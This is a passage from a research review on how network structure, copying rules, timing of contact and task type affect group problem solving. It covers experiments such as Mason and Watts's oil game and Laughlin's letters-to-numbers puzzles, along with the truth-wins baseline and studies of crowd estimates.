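| Clustering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Most steps between two members | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Facts found by search, counting repeats | 267 | 269 | 274 | 313 |
| Times the group found the average fact | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Different answers registered | 35 | 36 | 41 | 41 |

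Clustering helped people gather facts but reduced the number of different answers they registered. People in cliques spent less effort finding facts that somebody else already had, because they tended to know the same things and so could tell what was still missing. But members with more clustered contacts copied more of those contacts' answers, including more wrong ones. Measured by pay, the clustered networks outperformed the unclustered ones overall.

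The gain in fact-finding was smaller than the researchers' summary might suggest. Dividing the total number of facts by the number of repeats gives a rough estimate of 65 to 67 different facts per group in every network. The caveman groups therefore found about as much of the evidence as the others, but with fewer searches. Members of the ring had only two contacts each and searched more to make up for it, which partly explains the ring's figures. Cliques also seem to have helped facts reach the people who could use them, since people in clustered positions received fewer repeats from their contacts.

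The loss of variety hurt the cliques less than it would have in an experiment like Brackbill and Centola's. Each question had one correct answer and the clues pointed to it, so a group with enough clues had little need for many theories. Since people in the clustered networks earned more, gathering and passing on facts must have mattered more than keeping a variety of theories, at least for this task and these time limits. The opposite could easily be true for a task with fewer facts and more ways to interpret them.

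### What the measures explain

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

| Experiment | Task | Time allowed | Measure | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Guessing a number | Repeated guesses | Speed in finding the best number | Full network on one peak, small-world on several |
| Mason and Watts | Drilling for oil on a map | 15 rounds | Average earnings | Short paths |
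| Mason and Watts | Same | 15 rounds | Chance of finding the best spot | No significant difference |
| Shore and colleagues | Working out an attack plan from clues | 25 minutes | Pay for correct answers | Clustered |
| Derex and Boyd | Combining remedies | Repeated trials | Complexity of the remedies reached | Partly connected |
| Brackbill and Centola | Building a prediction model | 15 rounds | Best solution found | Lattice |
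| Brackbill and Centola | Same | 15 rounds | Average solution at the end | Lattice |

The two rows for Mason and Watts rely on *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf, 2014). Herrmann and colleagues point out that the efficient networks earned more but were not significantly more likely to find the best solution.

Scoring a game by total earnings favours networks that do well early. Suppose members of a fast network earn 50 points in the first round and 70 in every later round, while members of a slow network earn 50 for eight rounds and 85 after that. Over fifteen rounds, members of the fast network average 68.7 points a round and those of the slow one 66.3, although the slow network found the better solution. With five more rounds at the same levels, the slow network would be ahead, with 71.0 against 69.0. In Lazer and Friedman's model, fully connected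 groups were also ahead in the early rounds, so a fifteen-round game scored by total earnings could favour such groups even if the model were correct.

In a rerun of the oil game with search programs that choose spots by a statistical rule, He and colleagues found that short paths raised total earnings but made no difference by the last round. Groups of language models showed the same pattern when told to start at random. The results from the programs only weakly support the explanation, because nearly all the programs were close to the maximum score by the last round, so the networks with long paths had caught up but had no room to overtake.

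A group's average solution can also improve while its best solution gets worse. In a simulation by Akçakır and colleagues on a rugged landscape, sixteen fully connected members who only copied each other had a higher average than sixteen who worked alone, but their best solution was worse. Copying brings the weaker members up to the leader's level but stops them from finding anything better. A company that needs a single good design would therefore prefer the group working alone, while one that needs all its salespeople to do well would prefer the group that copies.

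The choice of measure can therefore explain why Mason and Watts's efficient networks earned more. But the simulations would lead us to expect their slower networks to find the best spot more often. The choice of measure doesn't explain why they didn't, and according to Herrmann and colleagues, the efficient networks found it slightly more often. The choice of measure also can't easily explain Brackbill and Centola's results, because the lattice did better on both measures. The two experiments had the same number of rounds, but a round of drilling and a round of statistical modelling are not equal amounts of search.

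Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the problem explains part of the remainder. They reran Lazer and Friedman's model with 20 choices and every level of ruggedness, and recorded how often at least one of the 100 members found the best solution. The line beat the full network only on moderately rugged landscapes, and the difference shrank towards zero at both extremes. On an easy problem, any group finds the answer, and on an extremely rugged one, a neighbour's good solution gives no clue to where a better one might be. They found the same pattern when they varied the number of cities in the travelling salesman problem, a route-planning problem. The oil map could have been too easy or too hard for the network to affect the chance of finding the best spot. However, nobody has placed the oil map on the same scale as the NK landscapes, and this explanation doesn't account for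 the higher earnings in efficient networks.

### How later work cites the oil experiment

Later papers sometimes cite Mason and Watts for the opposite of what they found. Brackbill and Centola correctly list the study as support for efficient networks in their introduction, but when they discuss their own results, they cite it alongside the idea that people in inefficient networks spend more time exploring. Barkoczi and Galesic, as well as Shore and colleagues, report that Mason and Watts found more exploration in the efficient networks.

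Other descriptions are accurate but easy to misread. Shore and colleagues list Mason and Watts's experiment among research suggesting that clustering can harm performance. Slow networks are often highly clustered, so this is evidence for fast networks, but a reader who takes "clustered" to mean "well connected" could conclude the opposite. Herrmann and colleagues' abstract mentions studies that "find no influence of the network topology on group performance", which fits Mason and Watts's result for finding the best spot but not their result for earnings.

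## How copying rules and timing change the effect of the network

In Lazer and Friedman's model, members copy the best solution they can see in full. Barkoczi and Galesic kept the set-up much the same but changed how members choose whom to copy. Slow networks performed better when members copied the most successful person they could see, while fast networks performed better when members copied the most common solution.

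### Copying the best or copying the majority

Their groups had 100 members, who searched an NK landscape with 15 choices for 200 rounds. In each round, a member looks at the solutions of either three or nine randomly chosen contacts. Under the "best member" rule she considers the highest-scoring solution in the sample, and under the "conformity" rule the most common one. She adopts it only if it scores higher than her own. If it doesn't, or if all the solutions in a conformist's sample are equally common, she tries one change to her own solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's model.

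Barkoczi and Galesic compared ten networks. In one, every member was linked to every other member. In the other nine, each member had exactly 19 contacts, about the same share of the group as players could see in Mason and Watts's oil game.

On a smooth landscape (K = 0), every rule eventually led the whole group to the best solution, and copying the best member got them there fastest. On a rugged landscape (K = 7), groups that copied the best member had the best solutions at first, but then settled on a single local optimum. Groups that followed the majority in samples of three ended with much better solutions than those groups, and also did better than members who only searched alone.

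Barkoczi and Galesic measured each network's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two members. Groups in networks with a larger diameter scored higher under the best-member rule (a correlation of 0.83) but lower under conformity (−0.77). These correlations are rough, since they rest on ten networks, some of which had the same diameter. In every network, conformity gave a higher final score than the best-member rule.

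The size of the gaps depends partly on the scoring. Like Lazer and Friedman, Barkoczi and Galesic divided each score by the best possible one and raised the result to the eighth power. A solution 90 percent as good as the best then counts as 0.43, and one 80 percent as good counts as 0.17. The group's average therefore mostly reflects how many members hold a nearly perfect solution.

### Why a fast network needs a slow rule

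A short calculation shows how differently the two rules treat a new discovery. Suppose some members of a fully connected group of 100 hold a solution that is better than all the others. Another member samples three people at random. Her chance of adopting the solution in that round is:

| Members who already hold it | Copying the best | Copying the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 28% | 3% |
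| 30 | 67% | 22% |
| 50 | 88% | 51% |

Under the majority rule, a solution held by one person cannot spread until someone else reaches it independently. Everyone searches alone at first, because there are 32,768 possible solutions and three random contacts nearly always hold three different ones. Copying begins when several members have reached the same peak, and it speeds up as more of them hold it.

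In a full network, once a solution has enough holders, it can reach everyone quickly. In a network with long paths, it has to be adopted by a majority in one neighbourhood after another, and each neighbourhood may already agree on something else. The slow network probably adds delay to a rule that has already given members time to search. The best-member rule creates no such delay, so the network has to provide it. Barkoczi and Galesic argue more generally that performance tends to drop when the rule and the network both favour exploring or both favour copying, and to rise when one favours exploring and the other copying.

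Sample size works in the same way. Under both rules, members who looked at three contacts ended up with better solutions on the rugged landscape than members who looked at nine. A small sample often misses the good solutions, so members search for longer.

Barkoczi and Galesic suspect that the oil players were conformists of a sort, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a spot that two or three of their contacts shared. This would help to explain why players in the efficient networks, whose contacts were less likely to agree, explored more. But the players' actual strategies are unknown, and real groups surely mix rules, whereas everyone in a simulated group follows the same one. (Groups of language models may follow neither rule, since He and colleagues found that the models copied their neighbours' positions largely regardless of payoff.)

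### Asking a contact for ideas

Both rules assume that people share finished solutions through their links. Suppose several doctors each have a theory about the same patient. A doctor who copies replaces her theory with a colleague's, but she could instead keep it and ask a neurologist what he would change.

Akçakır and colleagues simulated this second kind of contact, which they call collaboration. Sixteen members search a map of 100 by 100 cells, generated the same way as the oil maps. The program gives every member and every cell one of 100 skills at random. A member can see the eight cells next to her own, plus any cell within six units that matches her skill. When she collaborates, she also sees the cells within six units of her own position that match her contacts' skills. She then moves to the best cell she can see.

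Besides the eight adjacent cells, there are 104 cells within six units of a member's position, so each skill reveals about one of them. A member who works alone compares her position with about nine others. On a line, where she has two contacts, she compares it with about eleven. In the full network, where the sixteen members have about fifteen different skills, she compares it with about 23. She is stuck only if all of these are worse, so each extra contact with a new skill makes her less likely to get stuck at a local optimum. The group loses no variety, because nobody has given up her own position.

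The line did better than the full network when members only copied, but the full network did better, on both its best solution and its average, when they only collaborated. As the share of collaboration rose, the full network overtook the line at some intermediate point. When Akçakır and colleagues added links to the line at random, the average score fell in copying groups and rose in collaborating ones.

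In groups that only collaborated, the best member's discoveries never reached the worst member. A little copying closed most of the gap between them in the long run. In another version, members collaborated for the first few of ten rounds and copied for the rest. The full network then did best on both measures, since one round of copying brings everyone up to the level of the best member. On a line of sixteen people, a solution may need fifteen rounds to reach everyone, so groups that collaborated for too long ran out of time to share what they had found.

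In the model, a member can consult fifteen contacts in a single round without any penalty, which favors dense networks. When Akçakır and colleagues limited the number of contacts a member could consult, the benefit of dense networks shrank but the main pattern didn't change. Every skill is also equally useful in the model. A group of people with similar training would gain less from its extra links.

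Akçakır and colleagues say their result can reconcile Lazer and Friedman with Mason and Watts, but it fits the oil game poorly. The oil players could not give each other advice, so collaboration in this sense did not keep them exploring. The model's prediction for groups that only copy has better support, since the slower networks won in Brackbill and Centola's competitions.

### Copying part of a solution

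People also copy only part of what they see. Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone (2022), in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, studied this in groups of 100 on landscapes with 15 choices, for every K from 0 to 14. In each round, a member looks at one randomly chosen contact. If the contact's solution scores higher, a full copier takes all of it, while a partial copier takes each choice with probability one half. Otherwise, the member tries one change of her own. The runs lasted 2,500 rounds, by which point every group had stopped improving.

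Partial copiers did better than full copiers on every rugged landscape, and their lead grew with K. Among full copiers, a ring, where each member has two contacts, always did better than the full network. Among partial copiers, the ring's advantage largely disappeared for K between 4 and 7, and the full network did better for K above 10.

Groups that copy partially explore a lot at first and much less later, although the copying rule never changes. Two unrelated solutions with 15 choices differ on seven or eight of them, so copying half of one into the other nearly always produces a solution that neither member had. Once two solutions differ on only two choices, half of these copies reproduce one of them. The fully connected network gains most from the early phase because its members can combine solutions from anywhere in the group, whereas neighbours on a ring soon have similar solutions.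 With K = 6, fully connected groups that copied partially kept the most variety at first and then converged faster than the ring.

Partial copying can leave members worse off, however, because they adopt the mixture without checking whether it is better. For example, if the freelancer who has kept all three old programs (worth 0.5) half-copies somebody with two new ones (worth 0.6), she has an even chance of ending up with a single new program, worth 0.4. Such losses slow the group down, but they also allow members to leave a local optimum, which full copiers do only when they see something better.

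Campbell and colleagues then varied the number of choices copied. Copying a single choice worked best in the full network, while copying a few more was better on the ring. In another version, members randomly filled in the choices they hadn't copied. In the full network, this did worse than mixing two solutions when members copied up to four choices, but better when they copied between five and thirteen. So some of the benefit comes from disturbing solutions, whether or not the new parts are good.

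In Fontanari and Rodrigues's simulations, members also copied one choice at a time, but this did not protect large, fully connected groups. The likely reason is that members always copied from their best contact, who is the same person for nearly everybody in a full network, while Campbell and colleagues' members each looked at somebody different. The studies also differed in what they measured, with one using the time to find the best solution and the other the average score at the end.

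### Keeping variety for a while

The majority rule and partial copying both keep a group's solutions different for longer. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue that most of the arrangements known to help groups do so in this way. They claim that any mechanism that prolongs the variety of solutions will improve the solution the group eventually agrees on. The variety has to be temporary, because a group that never converges cannot use what it has found.

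They support this with six families of models, including NK landscapes, March's model of organizational learning and Zollman's model of scientific communities. The mechanisms they list include sparse networks, infrequent contact, errors in copying, mild distrust of outsiders, and reluctance to give up one's own solution for one that is only slightly better. All of these slow a group down, so a group that needs an answer quickly may be better off without them. The claim also assumes that members share a goal and agree on which solutions are better.

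This argument explains the reversals in the simulations. A slower network helps a group that would otherwise converge too early, but it mainly adds delay if the group's copying rule already prevents early convergence. Smaldino and colleagues accept that efficient networks can be preferable when another mechanism already preserves variety.

Campbell and colleagues' simulations provide the most direct numerical test of this idea, comparing the average share of distinct solutions in each group with its final score. Scores rose with variety up to a point and then fell, and the curves for ring and full networks largely overlapped. The best level of variety was higher on more rugged landscapes. The overlap supports the view that variety matters more than the network that produces it. However, the "any mechanism" claim is too strong, because more variety lowered scores past the peak.

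The hardest evidence for Smaldino and colleagues to explain is a large experiment in which, by their account, fully connected groups did best on complex tasks with local optima. They reply that people in these groups kept their solutions varied despite seeing everyone else's. In a follow-up on a similar task, players tracked what their neighbours were doing and avoided exploring the same places.

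This is a reasonable defence of the claim about variety, but it weakens any prediction about networks. If people in a dense network can keep their solutions varied, a manager can't tell from the network alone whether the group will converge too early. The principle is also easy to defend after the fact, because one can always say that a failed group had too little variety or too much. Researchers can test it only if they measure variety separately, for example by counting distinct solutions, and predict the result from that.

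Smaldino and colleagues also count an early experiment with five-person groups and symbol cards as support, because networks with the fewest open channels did best. This is weak evidence for their claim, because the task was to pool information and had no competing solutions to preserve.

### Contact in every third round

A group can also have variety first and copying later by changing when its members see each other's work. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this with groups of three people working on the travelling salesman problem. They had to find the shortest route that visits 25 cities on a map and returns to the start. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve a route, and earned 50 cents for every round in which their route was the shortest possible.

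The researchers randomly assigned groups to one of three conditions. In the first, members saw each other's latest routes and their lengths in every round. In the second, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. In the third, they never saw them.

| | Constant contact | Every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
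| Excess length of the group's best route | a third higher | baseline | about the same |
| Excess length of the average route | about the same | baseline | about 40% higher |
| Different routes tried, out of 51 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a member was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those rounds in which the member improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

The figures for excess length are approximate conversions of the logarithms in the researchers' regressions. "Close" means that 22 or 23 of a route's 25 legs were right and nobody in the group had found the shortest route yet.

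Groups with intermittent contact matched the better of the other two conditions on both measures. Their best routes were as good as those of people who worked alone, and their average routes were as good as those of groups in constant contact. They found the shortest route slightly more often than people working alone, but this difference could easily be chance. They also found it more often than groups in constant contact, and this difference was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each map and the members' skill.

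The last two rows suggest why. Members in constant contact were close to the shortest route more often because they could copy the leader, the member with the best route, but they rarely improved once they got there. Members who worked apart for two rounds came back with different routes. Even the leader, who had no better route to copy, improved most in the rounds with contact. A longer route can contain a correct stretch that the leader's lacks, so the leader could copy that part, much as in partial copying.

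In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with a click. This reduced the number of different routes by 20 to 29 percent and improved the average route, much as constant contact had done. The shortest route was then found in 39.1, 39.3 and 38.1 percent of trials in the three conditions. Saving one's best solution therefore seems to have much the same effect as always being able to see a successful neighbour's solution.

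Bernstein and colleagues tested only one interval and only groups of three, so we can't infer from their results how often a larger group should meet or whether its network would matter. They also expect no benefit on smooth problems, or on problems so rugged that part of a good solution is useless in another.

Other work also supports starting apart and connecting later. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, networks that gradually become denser can outperform any fixed network. In *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025), simulated foragers could learn only from others within a certain distance. They searched most efficiently when that distance kept them in separate clusters at first, and the clusters merged as information accumulated.

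### Speed, fidelity and time

Which network suits a rugged problem depends on how fast solutions spread, how faithfully members copy them, and how long the group can search. In Campbell and colleagues' set-up with full copying, each of 100 members looks at one random contact per round. By a rough calculation, the best solution takes over the full network in about ten rounds, because the number of people holding it roughly doubles each round at first. On a ring, it advances about half a step per round in each direction and needs about a hundred rounds.

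A member who flips one of her 15 choices at random in each round needs about 50 rounds, on average, to try changing each one. In the full network, copying therefore interrupts her long before she finishes, whereas on the ring she usually has time. The ring doesn't help if the search must stop after ten rounds, because by then the best solution will have reached only about a tenth of the group.

If time is short or the problem is smooth, a group should have a network that spreads solutions quickly and members who copy faithfully. If the problem is rugged and there is more time, the group should slow either the spread of solutions or the copying. It can use a sparse network in which members copy their best contact's whole solution, or a dense one in which members copy only parts, wait until several contacts agree, or ask for ideas. If it slows both, members may still hold different solutions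 when time runs out. A group that can change its habits during the search should let members work apart or exchange ideas first, then share solutions quickly and copy them fully near the end.

No experiment with people has varied all three quantities, so a group can use the rule to decide which way to adjust but not by how much.

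## Which tasks groups do better than their best member

The copying rules in the last section all require members to know how good each other's solutions are. Most landscape games show the score, but a doctor who hears a colleague's diagnosis has to judge from the colleague's reasons whether it is better than her own. Such judgments are much easier on some problems than on others. Psychologists have approached this by asking when a group does better than the same number of people working separately, and in particular when it does better than the best of them.

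### What a group could achieve

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner, in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine into one result. This determines how well a group could do if it wasted nothing, which Steiner called its potential productivity.

| Type of task | How contributions combine | Example | The group's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The results add up | Packing boxes | The sum of all members |
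| Disjunctive | The group uses one member's answer | A logic puzzle | The best member |
| Conjunctive | Everyone has to succeed | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The weakest member |
| Discretionary | The group decides how much each contribution counts | Guessing the weight of an ox | Depends on the weights it chooses |

A group's actual productivity is its potential minus what Steiner called process loss. If four people can each pack 30 boxes an hour but together pack only 100, their process loss is 20 boxes an hour. They may have got in each other's way, or worked less hard because nobody could see who had packed what.

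The same activity can belong to more than one type. In Leavitt's symbol task, one member could work out the answer for the whole group, which made the deduction disjunctive. But a trial ended only when all five students had thrown a switch, so the time depended on the last student to learn the answer.

Steiner's four types describe tasks that members do not split among themselves. For divisible tasks, where members produce separate parts, *Exploring software developers' work practices* (2021) equates the team's performance with the combined performances of its members. That assumption is safe only when the parts don't affect each other.

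### The truth-wins baseline

Comparing a group of four with one person says little about the value of discussion, since four people have four chances of knowing the answer. In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon worked out how well a group would do from its numbers alone. Suppose that each person solves a problem with probability p, that their successes are independent, and that the group adopts the right answer whenever at least one member has it. The group fails only if all n members fail, so it succeeds with probability

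P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3 and n = 4, this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. Psychologists call this rule "truth wins".

If groups of four solve the problem less often than 76% of the time, some of them have probably lost an answer that a member had or would have found alone. She may have kept quiet, or the others may have outvoted her. It is also possible that members tried less hard in a group, or that their errors were correlated, which makes the baseline itself too high. The loss can be large if a correct member needs support before the others will believe her:

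| Members who must have the right answer | Chance that a group of four succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 (truth wins) | 76% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1% |

A group that needs two correct members does only slightly better than one person, at 30%, and a group that needs a majority does much worse.

A result above the line means that members achieved something together that none of them would have achieved alone. This can happen without any special insight if a problem has several steps, the case covered by Lorge and Solomon's other model. Suppose a problem has two independent steps, and a person manages each with probability 0.55, and so both with probability 0.3. A group of four that can combine one member's first step with another's second step succeeds 92% of the time.

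In a much-cited study, Marjorie Shaw (not the Marvin Shaw of the network experiments) credited the superiority of groups to discussion between members. Lorge and Solomon used their models to show that differences in ability could have produced her results even if discussion had no benefit.

### When a correct member can convince the others

Whether truth wins depends on demonstrability, or how well a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) gave four conditions for it. The group must agree on a system for solving the problem, such as the rules of arithmetic, and must have enough information to solve it within that system. Members who haven't found the answer must know the system well enough to recognize the answer when somebody proposes it. And the member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

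In the truck problem from the network experiments, anyone who knows all six facts and can divide will accept the answer of seven trucks. A panel choosing between two job applicants doesn't meet the first condition, because its members can disagree about what makes a good employee, and it usually doesn't meet the second either.

The Wason selection task shows how much discussion can help on some problems. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students working alone chose correctly, compared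 with 75% of groups of five or six.

Under truth wins, only 38% of five-person groups and 43% of six-person groups would succeed, so these groups did far better than the baseline. Solving the problem takes two steps: seeing that 7 matters, and seeing that 4 does not, since a consonant behind it wouldn't break the rule. If the steps are independent and equally hard, each person has a 0.3 probability of getting each one, and groups that combine their members' steps would succeed 69% of the time with five people and 78% with six. The match with the observed 75% may be partly luck, since nobody measured the steps separately, but the calculation shows that groups can do far better than truth wins when each member recognizes the good parts of someone else's argument.

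### Letters and numbers

A team led by Patrick Laughlin looked for problems on which groups would beat their best members. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), ten letters stood for the ten digits in an unknown order. On each trial, players proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed the code and learned whether the guess was right. If the answer to A + B is DG, D must be 1, since two different digits add up to at most 17.

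Players can learn more from more complex equations. For example, the ten letters always add up to 45, so adding them all shows in one trial which letters stand for 4 and 5. A player who has never thought of this can see that it works as soon as someone suggests it.

On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. The three group sizes did not differ measurably. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, and Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) found much the same on other puzzles of this kind. Their groups of three beat pairs, single people, and the best individuals in comparison groups whose members had never met.

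Working in a group also improved members' later solo work. In *Group-to-Individual Problem-Solving Transfer*, sets of three people solved four letters-to-numbers problems, and some switched from working as a group to working alone after one, two or three problems. One group problem was enough to produce the improvement. Each problem had a new code, so members couldn't reuse an earlier answer and must have learned a method. This fits the idea that they understood their partners' reasoning and weren't just accepting their conclusions.

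Groups did less well when they had to find a rule that fits a series of examples. According to *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had ruled out. A single counterexample shows everyone that a rule is wrong, but a member with the correct rule can't prove it, because several rules may fit the same examples. A group at the level of its second-best member performs as if the right answer needed support from a second member, as in the second row of the table above.

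### The same puzzle at five levels of complexity

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied the complexity of a single puzzle. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student had a value for each room, and the goal was to get the highest total value without breaking rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". One simple version had 6 students, 4 rooms and 2 rules, and a complex one had 18 students, 8 rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the versions' complexity by how long a computer program took to find the best solution.

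First, 1,200 people each solved five of these puzzles alone so that the researchers could measure their skill. Then 828 of them solved five more, ranging from very low to very high complexity. In this second round, 237 people worked alone and 591 worked in groups of three whose members could chat and move students at the same time. The researchers compared each real group with a "nominal group" of three people who had worked alone. They used four benchmarks: a random member, and the members with the highest scores, the shortest times and the best ratio of score to time in the first five puzzles.

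The groups scored higher than a randomly chosen member at all levels of complexity but slightly lower than the highest-scoring member. They were less efficient (score divided by time) than the selected individuals on the simplest puzzles but more efficient than all of them on the most complex ones, where their speed more than made up for scoring slightly below the best member.

Almaatouq and colleagues explain the reversal by splitting the time groups took into stages. At every level of complexity, groups lost time by exploring further after finding their best solution and then by agreeing to submit. This lost time hardly changed with complexity. The time they saved in finding their best solution grew with complexity, and on complex puzzles it exceeded the time lost. The researchers could not tell whether groups saved time by dividing the work, taking turns, or settling for a good enough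 solution.

The efficiency ratio mostly reflects speed, because average scores only fell from about 95% to 85% of the maximum as the puzzles got harder, while the average time rose from about two minutes to six. The ratio also uses elapsed time, so it doesn't account for three people using three times as much labour as one person who finishes just as quickly.

If anything, the comparison on scores favored the groups, because the researchers picked the "best" individual by earlier performance, and that person was not always the best of the three on the new puzzle. The truth-wins baseline is a harder standard because it compares a group with whoever actually did best.

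The groups produced more solutions than the individuals, worked faster, and tried a wider range, but their best solution was no better than the highest-scoring individual's. They failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Anyone can check the value of a room plan by adding it up, so demonstrability alone did not lift these groups above their best member. This is probably because good moves don't accumulate here as deductions do in the letters problem. Knowing that D is 1 stays useful whatever else the group learns, but the best room for one student depends on where the others are.

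### Mapping a hundred tasks

A result from one puzzle may not hold for another, so *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) describes 102 tasks from published experiments by 24 features, such as whether an answer is objectively correct and whether members can usefully work on separate parts. A panel of 121 trained online workers rated the tasks on 23 of these features, giving each task about 23 ratings on average. Several of the rating questions come from Laughlin and Ellis, including whether others would recognize the right answer "without contest" once someone explained it.

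The researchers then chose 20 varied tasks, created three levels of complexity for each, and recruited 1,231 people to do them alone or in groups of three or six. They compared each group with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working alone. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of the 120 group conditions, but beat its best member in only 26%. On average, they beat the best member in 5 of the 20 tasks. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

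Groups had one of their largest advantages in unscrambling words and one of their smallest in moral reasoning. They also did better than their best member at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, although raters considered both tasks creative. Anyone can confirm that a word exists, while groups writing advertisements got caught up in discussing whether a slogan was appealing.

Hu and colleagues trained a statistical model on 15 tasks and used it to predict the results of the other five. Its typical error in predicting a group's advantage over its best member was 0.28. A model that used a traditional set of task types had a typical error of 0.37, no better than a model that ignored the task. Demonstrable correctness was the most useful predictor. Shuffling its values among the tasks raised the error by about 20%, compared with just over 10% for creativity and around 5% for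 whether a task could be divided.

This is good evidence that demonstrability matters beyond Laughlin's puzzles, but it is weaker than an experiment that varied demonstrability directly. The tasks differed in many ways, and the researchers tested the predictions on only five tasks. "Demonstrable correctness" also combines seven of the 24 features, so we can't tell which of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions mattered.

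The same study shows that a result from one task may not hold for another. As complexity increased, groups' advantage over a random individual again grew on the room assignment task but shrank on a game of hitting moles as they pop up.

In a task about finding ways to categorize foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a nominal group, whose members work separately. But producing ideas is close to what Steiner called an additive task, so the fair comparison is with all the individuals' ideas combined. Hu and colleagues note that a group of n people would need up to n times the best member's output to show a real gain over n people working separately.

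### Estimates and averages

Many questions have a correct answer that nobody in the group can demonstrate, such as how many sweets a jar holds. The average of independent guesses is often close to the right answer, because guesses that are too high cancel out guesses that are too low. Estimating an answer together is a discretionary task, and communication changes how much weight each person's guess gets.

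Lorenz and colleagues (*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 2011) asked 144 students in groups of twelve to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times, and in some conditions they saw the others' estimates or their average between rounds. Students who saw this information gave more similar estimates and became more confident, but their collective error did not fall. Hemmatian and colleagues say the collective error rose, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

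In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on its network. In groups of forty, people saw the average of their contacts' estimates and could revise their own. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate as members' estimates converged. In centralized networks, where one person was connected to everyone, the average moved towards that person's estimate and was more likely to become less accurate.

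For example, suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their estimates are 100, 120, 130, 140 and 160, which average 130. In each round, everyone moves halfway towards the average of their contacts' estimates, until they all agree.

| Arrangement | Estimate the group agrees on |
|---|---|
| Circle | 130 |
| Circle, but the member who said 100 moves only a fifth of the way each round | 123 |
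| Wheel with the member who said 100 as hub | 119 |
| Wheel with the member who said 160 as hub | 141 |

Every estimate counts equally in the circle, but in the wheel the hub's estimate makes up half of the final answer and the other four share the rest, because everyone on the rim listens only to the hub. The wheel beats the circle when the hub happens to be accurate, but nobody in the group knows whether it is. A wheel of a hundred members still gives its hub half the weight, so adding people doesn't cancel the hub's error as it would in an ordinary average. Hemmatian and colleagues report the same conclusion from formal models, in which connected groups reliably agree but agree on the truth only if influence is spread widely enough.

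Communication can help even when nobody can prove an answer is right, as in the second row. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less, which gave those people more weight in the final average. The influence a person gains from being a hub can easily outweigh this effect.

Groups can also exchange the smaller estimates behind an answer, which are easier to judge than the answer itself. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment that told some groups to share their estimates and others to split the question into smaller estimates and calculate the answer from them. Errors were 0.26 standard deviations lower in the groups that split the question, so the average one did better than about 60% of the groups that shared estimates. People who split the question alone did not gain in the same way. One possible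 reason is that a member who can't judge a national total may still notice that a colleague's figure for the average household is wrong.

*Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) proposes that groups beat the average of their members' estimates partly because members become more accurate during discussion. The usual explanation had been that groups give more weight to their more competent members. If the proposal is right, a group may gain from a communication link between members even if it then gives everyone's final estimate equal weight.

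### What the receiver has to recognize

A proposed answer competes with the one the receiver already holds, unlike a fact in a pooling task, so a link that carries answers helps only if the receiver can tell which is better. Suppose four people each have an independent 30% chance of being right. If they can't judge each other's answers and pick one at random, the group is right 30% of the time, the same as one person. If they have the same links but can all recognize the right answer, the group is right 76% of the time.

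Agreement among members can partly replace the ability to recognize a correct answer. If wrong answers are always different, two people with the same answer must both be right. A group that adopts any answer held by two or more members, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds about 45% of the time. This stops working when members tend to make the same mistake, because they may agree on a wrong answer.

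A group can also try to recognize good members rather than good answers. In two experiments, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (*When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 2014) found that groups were most likely to beat their best member when they followed a rule of identifying that member and building on her work. To do this, however, the group needs some evidence of who is best, and a member's being placed at the hub by the experimenter or the network is not such evidence. When answers can't be checked, a group is therefore safer if its members share reasons and intermediate steps, which others may be able to judge, than if they share only conclusions.

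## Dividing a problem whose parts interact

Members who share reasons and intermediate steps can still each work on the whole problem. When the problem is too big for that, the group has to divide it. How well this works depends mostly on how strongly the parts affect each other.

### Strong interactions inside, weak ones between

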